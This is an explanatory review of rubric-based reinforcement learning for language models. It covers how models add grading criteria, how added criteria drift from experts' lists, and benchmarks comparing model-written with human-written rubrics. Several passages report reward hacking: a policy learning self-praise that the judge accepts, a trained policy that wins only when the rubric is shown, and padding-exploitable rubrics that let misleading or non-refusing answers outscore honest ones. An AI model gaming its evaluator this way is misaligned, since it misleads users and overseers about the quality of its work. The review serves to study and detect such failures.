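# Detecting when model-added evaluation criteria drift from the experts' original criteria

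## How a model extends an expert's list of criteria

Many questions people ask language models have no single right answer, such as how to store insulin, how to plan a chemical synthesis, or what a survey of a research field should contain. Developers use rubrics to grade answers to these questions and to train models on the grades. A rubric is a set of weighted criteria. Each criterion is one checkable statement about a response, such as "says that unopened insulin should be refrigerated", and its weight sets how much it counts towards the score. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists four properties of a rubric: its criteria are explicit, organised, separable and independently checkable.

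An expert's list of criteria stays fixed while the model in training changes. Since 2025, several research groups have let a model add to the list. The criteria that experts wrote before any model changed the list are the seed criteria, those a model writes later are added criteria, and together they make up the extended rubric. The additions may bring the grading closer to what the experts would endorse on reflection, which is refinement, or move it further away, which is drift. Refinement and drift can look alike from outside, because in both cases the list changes and the model in training learns to score well on it.

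Models fill three roles. The policy is the model being trained, and it writes the responses. The judge reads a response and decides which criteria it meets. The rubric generator writes the new criteria. It can be an outside model or the policy itself under a different prompt, in which case the policy helps write the criteria used to judge its own responses.

### From criteria to a score

The usual score is the sum of the weights of the criteria a response meets, divided by the total positive weight:

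$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the response meets it and 0 if not. Criteria with negative weights describe faults, so a response that meets one loses points.

*EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a diabetic asks how to store insulin. A response earns 10 points for correct storage conditions and 7 for a warning about sunlight and heat, and loses 10 for falsely stating that insulin tolerates freezing or high temperatures. Its score is the sum of these points divided by 17, the total positive weight. A response with the right conditions and the warning scores 17/17, or 1. One with the right conditions alone scores 10/17, about 0.59. One that gives the right conditions but adds that freezing does no harm scores (10 − 10)/17, or 0.

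Research groups vary the formula. Guan and colleagues divide by the total positive or the total negative weight, whichever is larger, so that no score falls below −1. In the insulin example, the divisor is still 17. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give credit for each fault a response avoids and divide by the sum of all the weights, ignoring their signs. With this formula, an empty answer about insulin would earn 10/27, about 0.37, for not recommending the freezer.

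All the systems described here then train with group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning method in which the model being trained generates several responses to one question. The method subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, so only score differences within the group affect training. Responses that score above the mean become more likely, and those below it become less likely.

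### Why fixed lists run out

Suppose all eight responses in a group give the right storage conditions. Each gets the same 10 points, the subtraction removes them, and the criterion no longer contributes to the policy's training. A criterion that all current responses satisfy is called saturated. *EvoRubrics* (2026), a different system from EvoRubric, starts from the same observation that as the policy improves, more responses satisfy the list and the score becomes less able to distinguish between them.

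The most direct measurements come from *RARE* (2026), in which Tian, Xu and colleagues trained a small model to write video scripts. They counted how many of the initial criteria had saturated, meaning that they had given all eight scripts full marks at least once. The count rose throughout training, and faster towards the end. The team replaced saturated criteria with new ones about the remaining differences between scripts. In 78.2% of 3,336 such events, the new criteria gave the same eight scripts unequal scores again. But of 846 replacement criteria that the team followed into the second pass through the data, 207 had also saturated. A model, GPT-5.4, wrote the initial criteria in these runs, so an expert's list might saturate at a different rate.

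Fixed lists also miss faults that nobody foresaw. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a rubric for the question of how to test for carbon dioxide. Its only criterion is that the response mentions that limewater turns milky. Two responses meet it and get full marks, although one usefully adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and the other adds a true but needless remark about solubility in acid. The paper also cites self-praise, where a policy in training learns to state that its own advice is highly relevant and the judge accepts the claim.

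*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) describes a toy run in which the policy trained on a single request for a survey paper, with one initial criterion about citing the field's first paper. Some of the surveys it wrote contained Python code, which a rubric's author would be unlikely to think of forbidding. When a model could add criteria during training, it wrote one against irrelevant code, and the code became rarer.

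A stronger judge does not solve this problem. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy with a strong judge, then asked frontier models to compare it with the untrained version. The models preferred the trained policy when they were given the rubric, but the untrained one when they were not. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less factually correct, concise and relevant. The rubrics were generated automatically, so the result does not show that expert lists have this problem, but any list that mostly rewards including content encourages the same behaviour.

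Rezaei and colleagues give a mathematical argument for adding criteria. They assume a true set of criteria, only some of which are on the list. The error in the training gradient (the direction in which training pushes the policy) is then at most the total weight of the missing criteria times a factor that depends on the policy, so adding a missing criterion lowers this bound. The argument is sound, but it assumes that the new criterion belongs to the true set. A criterion that doesn't belong adds its own weight to the possible error, and the proof does not show how to tell whether a generated criterion belongs.

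### One round of EvoRubric

EvoRubric is the system that hands most of the work to the policy. Guan and colleagues built it on Qwen3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, which act as both policy and rubric generator. Each question has its own fixed base criteria and its own pool of added ones. A round goes like this:

1. The policy writes eight responses to the question.
2. Under a second prompt, the same model reads those responses, the base criteria and the pool, and writes four candidate sets of new criteria. The prompt asks for at most ten per set, on differences that the existing criteria miss, and permits an empty list.
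3. A frozen copy of the model from before training, the verifier, strikes out invalid criteria. For medical questions its prompt names six grounds for rejection, including conflict with medical fact, overlap with a base criterion, and rewards for mere length or formatting.
4. A frozen judge, GPT-OSS-120B, grades all eight responses on every surviving criterion. A criterion passes the discrimination test if the eight grades are not all equal.
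5. Each candidate set now yields eight total scores, one per response. The system correlates them with the average scores from the other sets. A set is eligible if its scores vary and the correlation exceeds 0.2.
6. The eligible set with the highest correlation goes into the pool. Saturated criteria leave it, and if more than ten remain, the oldest drop out.

The update then trains the model as both policy and rubric generator at once. The policy's score is its score on the base criteria plus a pool score, minus a penalty for very long output. Half of the pool score comes from the older added criteria and half from the average over the eligible new sets, so a new criterion affects training immediately, even if its set never enters the pool. The rubric generator's score rises when the verifier accepts a larger share of its criteria, when more of them separate the responses, and when its set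 agrees with the others.

The base criteria never change, and their score has the same range as the pool score no matter how many criteria are added. This keeps pressure on the policy to satisfy the base criteria but puts very little on the generator to stay close to them. The generator's reward has no term for distance from the base list, which appears in its prompt as an example of style and a list of criteria not to repeat. A set of new criteria could be far from anything the base list covers and still earn full reward, provided the verifier accepted it.

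In EvoRubric's main runs, the untrained Qwen3 model, not an expert, wrote the base list of two to eight criteria per question. The same untrained model then served as verifier. Only one variant, on the medical benchmark HealthBench, used experts' criteria, so EvoRubric mostly shows a model extending a list that a model wrote.

The insulin question shows what the additions look like. The wording below is condensed.

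| Criterion | Weight | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Gives correct storage: unopened in the refrigerator at 2–8°C; opened at room temperature for up to 28 days, depending on the formulation | +10 | base |
| States wrongly that insulin can go in the freezer or above 30°C | −10 | base |
| Warns against direct sunlight and heat | +7 | base |
| Gives separate durations by insulin type, such as up to 56 days for degludec, a long-acting insulin | +7 | added |
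| Advises rolling cloudy insulin gently instead of shaking it | +6 | added |
| Says to store pens in use as the label directs, often at room temperature | +6 | added |
| Refers the reader to the package insert, a pharmacist or a doctor for the specific product | +5 | added |

Three of the four additions trace back to particular responses. One response mentioned degludec and rolling cloudy insulin, and another discussed pens. The criterion on durations looks like a refinement, since it specifies what "depending on the formulation" left open. The rolling advice is sound but concerns use more than storage, and a physician might well leave it out. The referral is close to the generic "consult a doctor" that the verifier's prompt lists as a reason for rejection. All four additions reward including more information, but someone who keeps one vial in the refrigerator could reasonably prefer a shorter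 answer that meets only the base criteria.

### Two systems with an outside generator

In DR Tulu, the policy answers research questions by searching the web, and GPT-4.1 writes the criteria. Before training, GPT-4.1 uses search results to draft a permanent list for most questions; some questions come with a list from an existing dataset. At each training step, GPT-4.1 reads the policy's current responses and their search records, then proposes new criteria. Positive criteria cover strengths or facts missing from the list, and negative ones cover bad habits the responses share, such as copying sources word for word. The judge can give half marks. The system drops added criteria on which all responses score the same, ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores, and keeps the highest-ranked. GPT-4.1 can draw on the facts in the search records when it writes criteria, but the system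 has no separate verifier and no test of agreement between sets of criteria, and training never changes GPT-4.1.

In its main runs, Rezaei and colleagues' system, OnlineRubrics, starts from lists that people wrote, which average 10.4 criteria per prompt for general questions and 18.0 for science and mathematics. Of the three systems, it is therefore the closest to extending an expert's list. At each step, an outside model, o3-mini, compares eight pairs of responses. Each pair has one response from the current policy and one from a reference policy, which is either the model before training or the version from the previous step. The generator turns the differences into weighted criteria and is instructed not to add any from its own knowledge. A second pass merges duplicates and leaves about eight criteria, which are used alongside the human-written ones for that step only.

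In one published example, a chemist has glyoxal, a simple two-carbon compound, and wants to make a particular ring-shaped molecule from it. The experts' list has 20 criteria, and their positive weights sum to 51. The system used o3-mini to add 13 more with a combined weight of 43, nearly half of the positive weight in the extended rubric. Many of the additions require more detail on monitoring each reaction, purification, and scaling up. One changes an expert rule. The experts required glyoxal as the starting material without exception, but the added criterion allows a different one if it has a strongly justified economic or safety advantage. A response that makes good use of this exception loses 5 points on the experts' criterion and can gain 4 on the model's.

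### Separation and importance

All three systems look for criteria that tell current responses apart. This is sensible for training, because a criterion that scores every response the same gives the model nothing to learn from. But the reward for separating responses doesn't depend on whether experts care about the difference. For example, if four of eight insulin answers use bullet points, the criterion "uses bullet points" separates them perfectly, even if experts don't care about bullet points.

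Ranking criteria by the spread of their scores, as DR Tulu does, can put trivial differences first. For a yes-or-no criterion that a share $p$ of the responses meets, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which peaks when half of them meet it. At equal weight, a criterion about bullet points that half the responses meet scores 0.5, while a criterion about a dangerous error that one response in eight commits scores about 0.33.

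Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a criterion that separates responses "may encode an unsupported requirement" and that agreement among sets of criteria does not establish correctness. EvoRubric's four sets come from the same model, given the same eight responses, so a preference for thoroughness would appear in all four and raise the correlation. The verifier is the only safeguard aimed at validity, and Guan and colleagues had human annotators audit the criteria it accepted.

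Some methods can check generated criteria against an outside reference. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) uses questions with checkable final answers, and counts a generated criterion as valid only if responses differ on it and meeting it correlates with reaching the correct answer. Questions about insulin storage have no such answer key. The nearest substitute is the judgement of the experts who wrote the seed, but none of the three loops consults them after training begins.

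## When a change of criteria is refinement and when it is drift

People revise their own criteria too, even when no model is being trained. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, called this "criteria drift" after watching nine practitioners use EvalGen in think-aloud sessions of up to 40 minutes. In EvalGen, a model suggests criteria for judging another model's outputs, and the user edits the suggestions and marks outputs as good or bad. By default, the outputs came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was told to extract up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets. The term "criteria drift" covers any change in criteria that results from grading outputs, so it includes refinement as well as drift.

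Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how many outputs failed, both wanted to require it of most entities instead. Another participant, unsure how to treat hashtags, said that "it's hard to know until you see it".

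It is unclear whether the change from "all" to "most" was an improvement. GPT-3.5's instructions called for entities that a knowledge base like Wikipedia would contain, and never mentioned proper nouns. Wikipedia has articles on plenty of common nouns, so the original criterion may have been too strict. But the two participants may also have relaxed it to match what GPT-3.5 could do. The study recorded what people changed, but did not test whether the new criteria led to better grading.

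In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), five dietitians, five maths teachers, ten lay users and five language models wrote criteria from a question alone, then revised or extended them after reading three model-written answers. Before reading the answers, the dietitians wrote no criteria about how understandable an answer should be. Afterwards, they wrote an average of 4.2 each. They also added criteria in response to faults in the answers. For example, one dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended both.

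The models mostly turned features of the answers into criteria and did not add criteria for what was wrong or missing. Some of their additions contradicted the experts' criteria. In one nutrition scenario, Claude 3.5 Sonnet required an explanation of how refined grains relate to the glycaemic index, while a dietitian wanted answers to avoid the term "glycaemic index". These were 2024 models with minimal instructions, so newer ones may do better. Experts also copied what they saw. One asked for a bulleted list of foods after reading answers with clear formatting. Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask how much of the change in criteria was real and how much was overfitting to the three answers.

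The two studies lead to different advice about when experts should set their criteria. One practitioner who had started with criteria said that EvalGen should make everyone look at 20 examples first. Szymanski and colleagues recommend collecting experts' criteria before they see any outputs, then asking them to review outputs if time allows. This second approach takes longer, but it keeps a record of what the experts believed before any model could influence them.

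### What the seed is evidence of

Neither study supports treating an expert's first list as a complete account of what the expert values. The list is good evidence that the expert values the criteria on it, but only weak evidence that the expert considers other criteria unimportant. A physician who writes nothing about freezing insulin may think it doesn't matter, or may never have imagined that an answer would recommend it. An extended rubric can therefore differ greatly from the expert's original list without being worse.

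In educational measurement, which has dealt with this problem for decades, the quality a test is supposed to measure is called the construct. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, treats a test as one indicator of the construct, not as its definition. He describes two ways a test can fail. In construct under-representation, the test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the construct. In construct-irrelevant variance, the test is too broad, so scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. He holds that every assessment has both.

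An added criterion can improve an evaluation by covering a relevant quality that the original criteria missed, or worsen it by making scores depend on something irrelevant. It can also do both. For example, the added criterion on storage times for each type of insulin fills a gap but also rewards longer answers.

Messick describes the irrelevant part as *reliable* variance, so repeated scoring won't reveal it. A judge that consistently rewards length will give the same answers the same scores each time. EvoRubric's test of agreement between sets of criteria has the same weakness.

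What counts as irrelevant also depends on how people define the construct. In Messick's example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader "mathematical power" that the US National Council of Teachers of Mathematics wants schools to develop. Similarly, advice to roll cloudy insulin gently is irrelevant if the construct is correct storage but relevant if it is keeping insulin usable. Experts have to choose the definition, because it can't be determined statistically.

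### Competing standards for a good addition

Under one standard, an addition is acceptable only if it follows from the seed or from the task behind it. *RubricArmor* (2026), a system in which models repair faulty rubrics, uses the task-based version. Its prompt instructs the reviewing model to reject restrictions that the task does not support and changes that exclude valid answers. The prompt also states that a changed verdict alone does not prove that a repair works. This standard excludes invented criteria, but applied strictly, it also excludes preferences that experts discover only by grading.

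Another standard is whether experts endorse an added criterion when they see it. This is easy to check. Eight of the nine EvalGen users were pleased that the suggested criteria reflected what they wanted, but people can approve a sensible-sounding criterion without foreseeing which answers it will penalise.

Shankar and colleagues also compared EvalGen with SPADE, a tool that writes its checks without human input on which criteria matter. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad ones and SPADE's nine caught 49%, while both tools wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. On medical transcripts, the two tools did equally well even though SPADE added a check for neutral tone that the researchers had not chosen for EvalGen, so criteria that nobody asked for can be harmless. Human choice of criteria may not explain the whole gap on product descriptions, because the tools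 also select their checks differently and the researchers both chose EvalGen's criteria and graded the outputs.

A more demanding standard is agreement with expert verdicts on new cases. *RubricCraft* (2026) takes a similar approach, treating a rubric like a software test and counting its false passes and false fails. *GrowLoop* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a system that uses experts' ratings to build rubrics for human-like conversation. A user keeps telling a chatbot to stop talking, and it replies that it will stop and keep the user company quietly. The human score was 1 out of 2, but the judge gave 2 because the criterion on length tested only whether the content was on topic. After the system reworded the criterion to test whether the user had requested the content, the judge's score fell to 1.

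The new wording also gave the right score on a second conversation with the same pattern in different words, and a plain "OK" still got full marks there. Lin and colleagues wrote the second conversation to match the first, so the test was easy, but it is better evidence of refinement than the text alone.

The last standard is whether the addition improves outcomes, which is closest to what people want from a rubric. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) argues that even experts may struggle to say which of two rubrics is better, and that comparisons should reflect performance on the downstream task and discourage unnecessary criteria. Someone still has to choose the outcome, though, and if it is a score from another rubric or model judge, the same doubts apply to that score.

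These standards can conflict. In another GrowLoop conversation, a user whose check-up shows raised uric acid and a liver enzyme at 58, where the normal limit is 40, asks whether to go back to hospital. The chatbot says the results are not that serious, suggests lifestyle changes and a retest in a month or two, and advises against going straight for a batch of tests. Three experts scored the reply 2, 2 and 1. The judge, applying the rubric, gave it 0 for making a diagnosis and discouraging a medical visit.

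The rubric is wrong if judged by agreement with the experts. But a rule against discouraging medical care is a natural extension of a concern with safety, and Lin and colleagues think the rubric caught a fault the experts had overlooked. The effect on outcomes is uncertain, because the reply could delay treatment but did recommend a retest. The rule would be a refinement if the experts accepted the objection after seeing it, but applying it here would be drift if they replied that a retest was the right advice.

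### Text, weights, judge and experts

A rubric can diverge from its experts' views if the text or weights of the criteria change, the judge applies the same text differently, or the experts change their minds.

Changes in wording are the easiest to see. Rezaei and colleagues had a model compare the rubrics from the start and end of training. The later rubrics more often required evidence, reproducibility and practical feasibility, and some penalised answers for listing too much. Rezaei and colleagues present these changes as improvements, and they may be, but comparing the texts shows only what changed, not whether the experts would approve.

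Adding criteria can shift the weights of the original ones even when no one edits them. In the insulin example, the two positive base criteria are worth 17 points and the four additions are worth 24. If all six go into one list, an answer that meets both positive base criteria and none of the additions falls from 17/17 (1) to 17/41 (about 0.41). An answer that leaves out the correct storage conditions but meets everything else rises from 7/17 (about 0.41) to 31/41 (about 0.76), so it now outscores the first. A physician could approve each of the four additions separately and still object to that ranking.

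The judge's reading matters because verdicts do not always follow the criterion's text. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with responses from the open models Gemma and LLaMA. A small model reversed the meaning of each criterion while the response stayed the same. The verdict flipped in only 16.8% of the pairs with Gemma and 32.2% of those with LLaMA. Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been correct, since an answer that never mentions ibuprofen meets neither "recommends ibuprofen" nor "advises against ibuprofen". Even so, the result suggests that a large change in a rubric's wording can leave many of its verdicts unchanged.

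What a criterion means in practice can also change while its text stays the same. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) calls this "semantic drift" and gives three causes: the policy's responses change, the policy learns to satisfy the wording but not the intention, or further training changes the judge. It suggests checking for drift by scoring a frozen set of responses repeatedly.

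There is less evidence for semantic drift than for changes of text. Shan and Shao describe semantic drift as a synthesis of the literature, not an established finding. The system they describe as direct evidence went from the criterion "Ensure mathematical accuracy" to stating that the answer is 144, which is a change of text. If the judge scores each response on its own, only one of their three causes, a changed judge, would alter the verdict on an old response.

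Experts' views can change while the rubric and the judge stay the same. New medical guidance might suddenly make a seed criterion wrong, or experts who read hundreds of answers may gradually come to care about things they had not considered. In both cases their agreement with the rubric falls, so a fall in agreement does not by itself show that the added criteria are at fault.

### When experts disagree with each other

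Experts often disagree with each other. Lin and colleagues had three experts rate 712 responses, four for each of 178 conversations, as fatal (0), poor (1) or good (2). All three gave the same score to 364 responses, or 51.1%. Lin and colleagues require the judge to match the experts' score on these, but only to give a reasonable score on the other 348.

Many of the disputes look like differences of taste. In one conversation, a user who has just argued with her boyfriend says she is going to bed, and the chatbot tells her to sleep and not think about it too much. One annotator found this too brief to be comforting, while another thought it rightly respected her wish to be alone. Forcing a single correct answer here would mean picking one annotator's taste. Chat may be an extreme case, and experts would probably agree more on questions such as how to store insulin.

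The split gives a clearer test for drift on the half where the experts agree, because new criteria that change a verdict all three experts share are probably wrong. On unanimous responses from new conversations, the rubric's verdicts matched the experts' in 78% of 355 pairwise comparisons, counting ties, against 58% for the next-best methods. But the boundary between agreed and disputed responses is rough, since a fourth expert would have disagreed with some of the unanimous scores, and one careless rating is enough to make a response look disputed.

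In the half of the responses on which the experts disagree, a single changed verdict is little evidence of drift, but a pattern of changes could be strong evidence. Suppose the judge used to prefer brief and warm replies about equally often, and with the new criteria it prefers the brief reply every time. Each verdict would be defensible, but the rubric would now favour one side of a question that divides the experts. Checking only the responses on which the experts agree would miss this change.

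The requirement that a score be "reasonable" also needs an independent judge. The liver-test reply is one of the disputed cases, and the rubric scored it 0, lower than any expert did. Lin and colleagues still count that score in the rubric's favour. They may be right, but if the people who build a rubric also decide which of its scores are reasonable, the requirement rules out very few of them. Elsewhere they propose a better test, whether experts would find the judgement reasonable on reflection, but experts who didn't build the rubric would have to apply it.

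### If the experts change too

One objection is that if experts keep changing their views, a rubric has nothing fixed to drift from. Shankar and colleagues are somewhat sympathetic to this. They doubt that their participants' criteria would have settled with more time, because the participants were adapting to the outputs they saw. They compare this to courts, where new cases keep coming in and the criteria are never final. They also question the common assumption that a true set of labels exists and only needs collecting.

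Experts' standards can change over time, but we can measure the change by having the experts grade the same responses again months later, without seeing their earlier grades. If their grades stay the same while the grades given using the rubric move away from them, the rubric has drifted. The experts' original criteria are out of date if the experts' grades have changed and the rubric-based grades have not.

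The difficult case is when the rubric and the experts' criteria move in the same direction. Both may have improved, or the policy may have influenced both. If the policy has learned to write long answers, the rubric generator and the experts both see long answers and may come to expect them. Szymanski and colleagues found that experts, lay users and models converged after reading the same answers, and they offer a similar explanation, that people who update their beliefs on the same evidence tend to move the same way. High agreement between the rubric and the experts is not reassuring in this case.

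One remedy is to ask experts who have never seen the policy's outputs. Another is to show the same experts outputs from a different model. For example, the two practitioners who relaxed their proper-noun criterion could have graded a model that extracted only proper nouns. If they went back to requiring "all", their earlier change was probably an adjustment to a weak model, but if they kept "most", it would look more like a considered view of the task. Neither study tried this.

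The objection does hold in one situation, when an expert grades the same answer twice, a month apart, and gives different grades for no reason they can name. No rubric can then be closer to or further from that expert's view of the answer. Repeated grading shows how often this happens, and therefore how small a drift is detectable.

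## Benchmarks that compare model-written with expert-written criteria

One way to look for drift is to compare a model's criteria with a list that people wrote for the same question and count the matches. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for 1,147 pairs of responses from existing datasets, in which people had already marked the better response. It includes only hard pairs, such as those where the worse response is at least 1.5 times as long as the better one, has neater formatting, or has a more confident tone.

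For each instruction, two annotators separately wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing either response. A senior reviewer then merged their criteria into a single list of two to ten, keeping only those with consensus. The nine annotators were practitioners and doctoral students in computer science or related fields, so their lists, though careful, are not equivalent to a physician's rubric.

### Recall and precision against a human list

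If the human list has $M$ criteria and the model's list covers $H$ of them, recall is $H/M$. Precision is the share of the model's criteria that match something on the human list. Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched share the "hallucination rate", although unmatched criteria may still be sensible. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$.

Suppose a physician writes three criteria on storing insulin, and a model that has not seen them writes six. If two of the model's criteria match two of the physician's, recall is 2/3, precision is 1/3 and F1 is about 0.44.

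Zhang and colleagues tested five published methods of generating criteria. Recall ranged from 26.3% to 53.8%, and precision from 23.8% to 45.9%. CheckEval, which starts from broad criteria that people curated, had the highest recall. Zhang and colleagues think the curated criteria probably explain this, but CheckEval's lists are also long, averaging 14.6 criteria, and a longer list has more chances to match the experts' criteria. OpenRubric wrote slightly longer lists without starting from curated criteria and reached 47.5% recall, so the benefit of curated criteria could be small.

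The missing criteria affect judging accuracy. DeepSeek-v3.2 picked the response that people preferred in 38.8% of pairs with no list of criteria, 57.8% with a list it wrote itself, and 84.9% with the human list. The human list added 27.1 percentage points over the model's own, a relative gain of 47%. (Zhang and colleagues sometimes write the gap as "27%".) Across the seven models tested, the gain ranged from 22.1 to 28.3 points. On a sample of 100 pairs, human judges were also right more often with human lists (92%) than with lists from Gemini (61%), so the errors come more from the lists than from the judges. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, because Zhang and colleagues chose pairs in which surface features mislead.

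Newer methods have not closed the gap. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to draft, extend and prune criteria, and reached 59.8% on the same benchmark, counting only pairs whose scores differed clearly. A stronger generator might do better.

These experiments replace one list with another, whereas an extended rubric keeps the experts' criteria and adds to them. With two human criteria drawn at random, Gemini-3-Flash judged correctly 75.4% of the time, against 58.0% with its own full list. Generated lists usually include about two of the four to six human criteria, along with others, so the extra criteria may outweigh the ones that matter. But the human criteria that models recover may also be mainly the obvious ones, which both responses meet and which therefore don't help the judge choose between them. Judging the pairs with the human list and the model's additions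 together would distinguish between these explanations, but RubricBench doesn't include that test.

### Where the extra criteria go

Zhang and colleagues had another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, rate how necessary each criterion was to the user's request. It put 17.9% of 732 model-written criteria in the lowest category, for irrelevant or invented requirements, compared with 10.1% of 574 human-written ones. It also rated 12.8% of the model-written criteria as extremely rigid, compared with 7.7% of the human-written ones. A reviewer had already pruned the human-written lists, so 10.1% is surprisingly high, and some of these ratings are probably wrong.

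Such criteria can reverse a verdict. In one case, a user asks for generic Java code that converts SQL queries into queries for MongoDB, a database that does not use SQL, and wants it "to handle all the cases". The human list requires the response to admit that this is unrealistic, define which queries it supports, and implement those. The model's list requires the code to handle all cases and to use a particular parsing library and design pattern, neither of which the user mentioned.

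One response offers a partial converter and claims it handles everything. The other explains why full coverage is infeasible and proposes a converter for a subset. People preferred the honest response, but under the model's criteria it fails for being incomplete, and the misleading one scores higher. Even if a seed had included the human criterion on feasibility, the model's additions would still have shifted the score toward the misleading response.

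In another case, a user asks how much 120,000 in savings will grow to after 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human-written list rewards asking for the rate, while the model-written list checks the arithmetic and so rewards a response that assumes 3%.

The pattern is strongest in safety questions, where judges using model-written lists of criteria were right 25% to 39% of the time, worse than guessing. With human-written lists, they were right at least 88% of the time. The human lists required a refusal where one was appropriate, while the model-written example that Zhang and colleagues print rewards carrying out the request in full. In all these cases, only the human-written criteria test whether the instruction should be followed as written.

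### Deciding whether two criteria match

Recall and precision depend on what counts as a match. The crudest way to match criteria is to count shared words. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that a method of generating criteria can improve its word overlap with human criteria and still do poorly when a model compares the meanings.

To measure embedding similarity, an embedding model turns each criterion into a list of numbers, and two criteria match if the cosine of the angle between their lists exceeds a chosen threshold. This method catches paraphrases but can miss a small change that reverses a verdict. For example, "says that opened insulin keeps for up to 28 days" is nearly identical to the same sentence with 56 days, but a response that says 28 meets the first criterion and fails the second.

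Embeddings handle such differences badly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025), 13 embedding models averaged 54% on retrieval questions that depended on numerical details, where guessing would score 50%. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that numbers with shared digits often get more similar embeddings than numbers close in value. Embeddings also handle negation badly. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) reports similarities of 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96 between "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour", depending on the embedding model.

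A model can instead read both criteria and decide whether they match. Zhang and colleagues told their model to accept a match only if the two criteria would pass and fail essentially the same responses. On a sample of 200 generated criteria, people agreed with its decisions 79% of the time. But about 69% of generated criteria match nothing, so a matcher that always answered "no match" might agree with people almost as often.

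*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) uses a looser prompt, which tells a model to rate the overlap between whole lists of criteria and ignore differences in wording and granularity. "Gives a storage time for opened insulin" could then cover the criterion that specifies 28 days. *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) is stricter. For financial questions, it counts a match only if the generated criterion also contains the value the expert expects.

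The matching method can greatly change the measured agreement between generated and expert criteria. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) compared generated criteria with physicians' criteria from HealthBench. F1 was around 0.5 with one matching prompt and as low as 0.1 with a stricter one. A rise in unmatched criteria during training is therefore evidence of drift only if the matching rule and the matching model stay fixed.

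Human coders, who read the two lists and mark the matches, can use their knowledge of the subject. A pharmacist would know that 28 and 56 days can both be right, for different insulins. But coding is slow, and coders differ over how much detail a match needs. Even perfect matching ignores the criteria's weights. Missing a criterion about a dangerous error lowers RubricBench's recall no more than missing one about tone.

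### Judging the criteria without a human list

Human-written rubrics can also be poor, so in *RIFT*, Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) had experts look for faults in both human-written and model-written rubrics. Three experts developed a list of eight failure modes over four rounds, using 85 rubrics and 255 annotations from five sources. They then labelled 50 new rubrics and tested how well automatic detectors found the same faults.

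The table gives the share of rubrics with each fault and the F1 of the best detector. The last column is roughly the F1 a detector would get by flagging every rubric, calculated from the number of faulty rubrics.

| Group | Failure mode | Human-written | Model-written | Best F1 | F1 if all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Subjective: uses words like "clear" without saying what counts | 52.6% | 86.7% | 0.93 | 0.84 |
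| Reliability | Non-atomic: bundles several requirements into one | 26.3% | 60.0% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Reliability | Ungrounded: requires checking facts but gives no means to do so | 42.1% | 46.7% | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Content validity | Misaligned or rigid: grades the wrong goal or is needlessly strict | 63.2% | 20.0% | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Content validity | Missing criteria: omits a requirement of the prompt | 47.4% | 36.7% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
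| Consequential validity | Hackable: gives full marks for padding or other tricks | 0.0% | 13.3% | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Consequential validity | Low signal: scores good and bad responses alike | 21.1% | 40.0% | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Consequential validity | Redundant: counts one requirement twice | 26.3% | 23.3% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The headline result, 0.93 for detecting subjective wording, is only slightly better than the score from flagging every rubric, because most rubrics have that fault. Detectors improve more on that baseline for misaligned or rigid rubrics, the fault closest to drift. The two models used as detectors, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, found none of the hackable rubrics, which a policy in training could exploit. Measuring how often different judges agreed gave the best score for hackable rubrics, but the test set had only about four of them. All the best scores are somewhat inflated because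 each is the highest of seven detectors' scores on the same small test set.

RIFT and RubricBench seem to disagree about who writes needless requirements. In RIFT, human rubrics were misaligned or rigid about three times as often as model-written ones (12 of 19 against 6 of 30), though the samples are small. Length may explain part of the difference. One of the two human sources averages 1,059 words per rubric, against 68 to 145 for the model-written sources, and a longer rubric has more room for at least one bad criterion. Rigidity is also hard to judge, and expert agreement on it was 80%, the lowest for any fault. Still, when a model departs from an expert's criteria, it may sometimes be leaving out a mistake the expert made.

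### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

If human lists are imperfect and experts are expensive, one alternative is to check whether several models agree. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) tested this in *Learning to Judge* with a framework called GER-Eval. Five models wrote criteria for dialogue, instruction following, news summaries and biomedical summaries, then used them to score outputs.

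Siro and colleagues first checked whether a model gave the same scores with and without worked examples in its prompt. Across the 20 combinations of model and dataset, agreement ranged from 41% to 92%, with a median of about 70%. The models were fairly consistent, but less consistent than a judge in a training loop should be.

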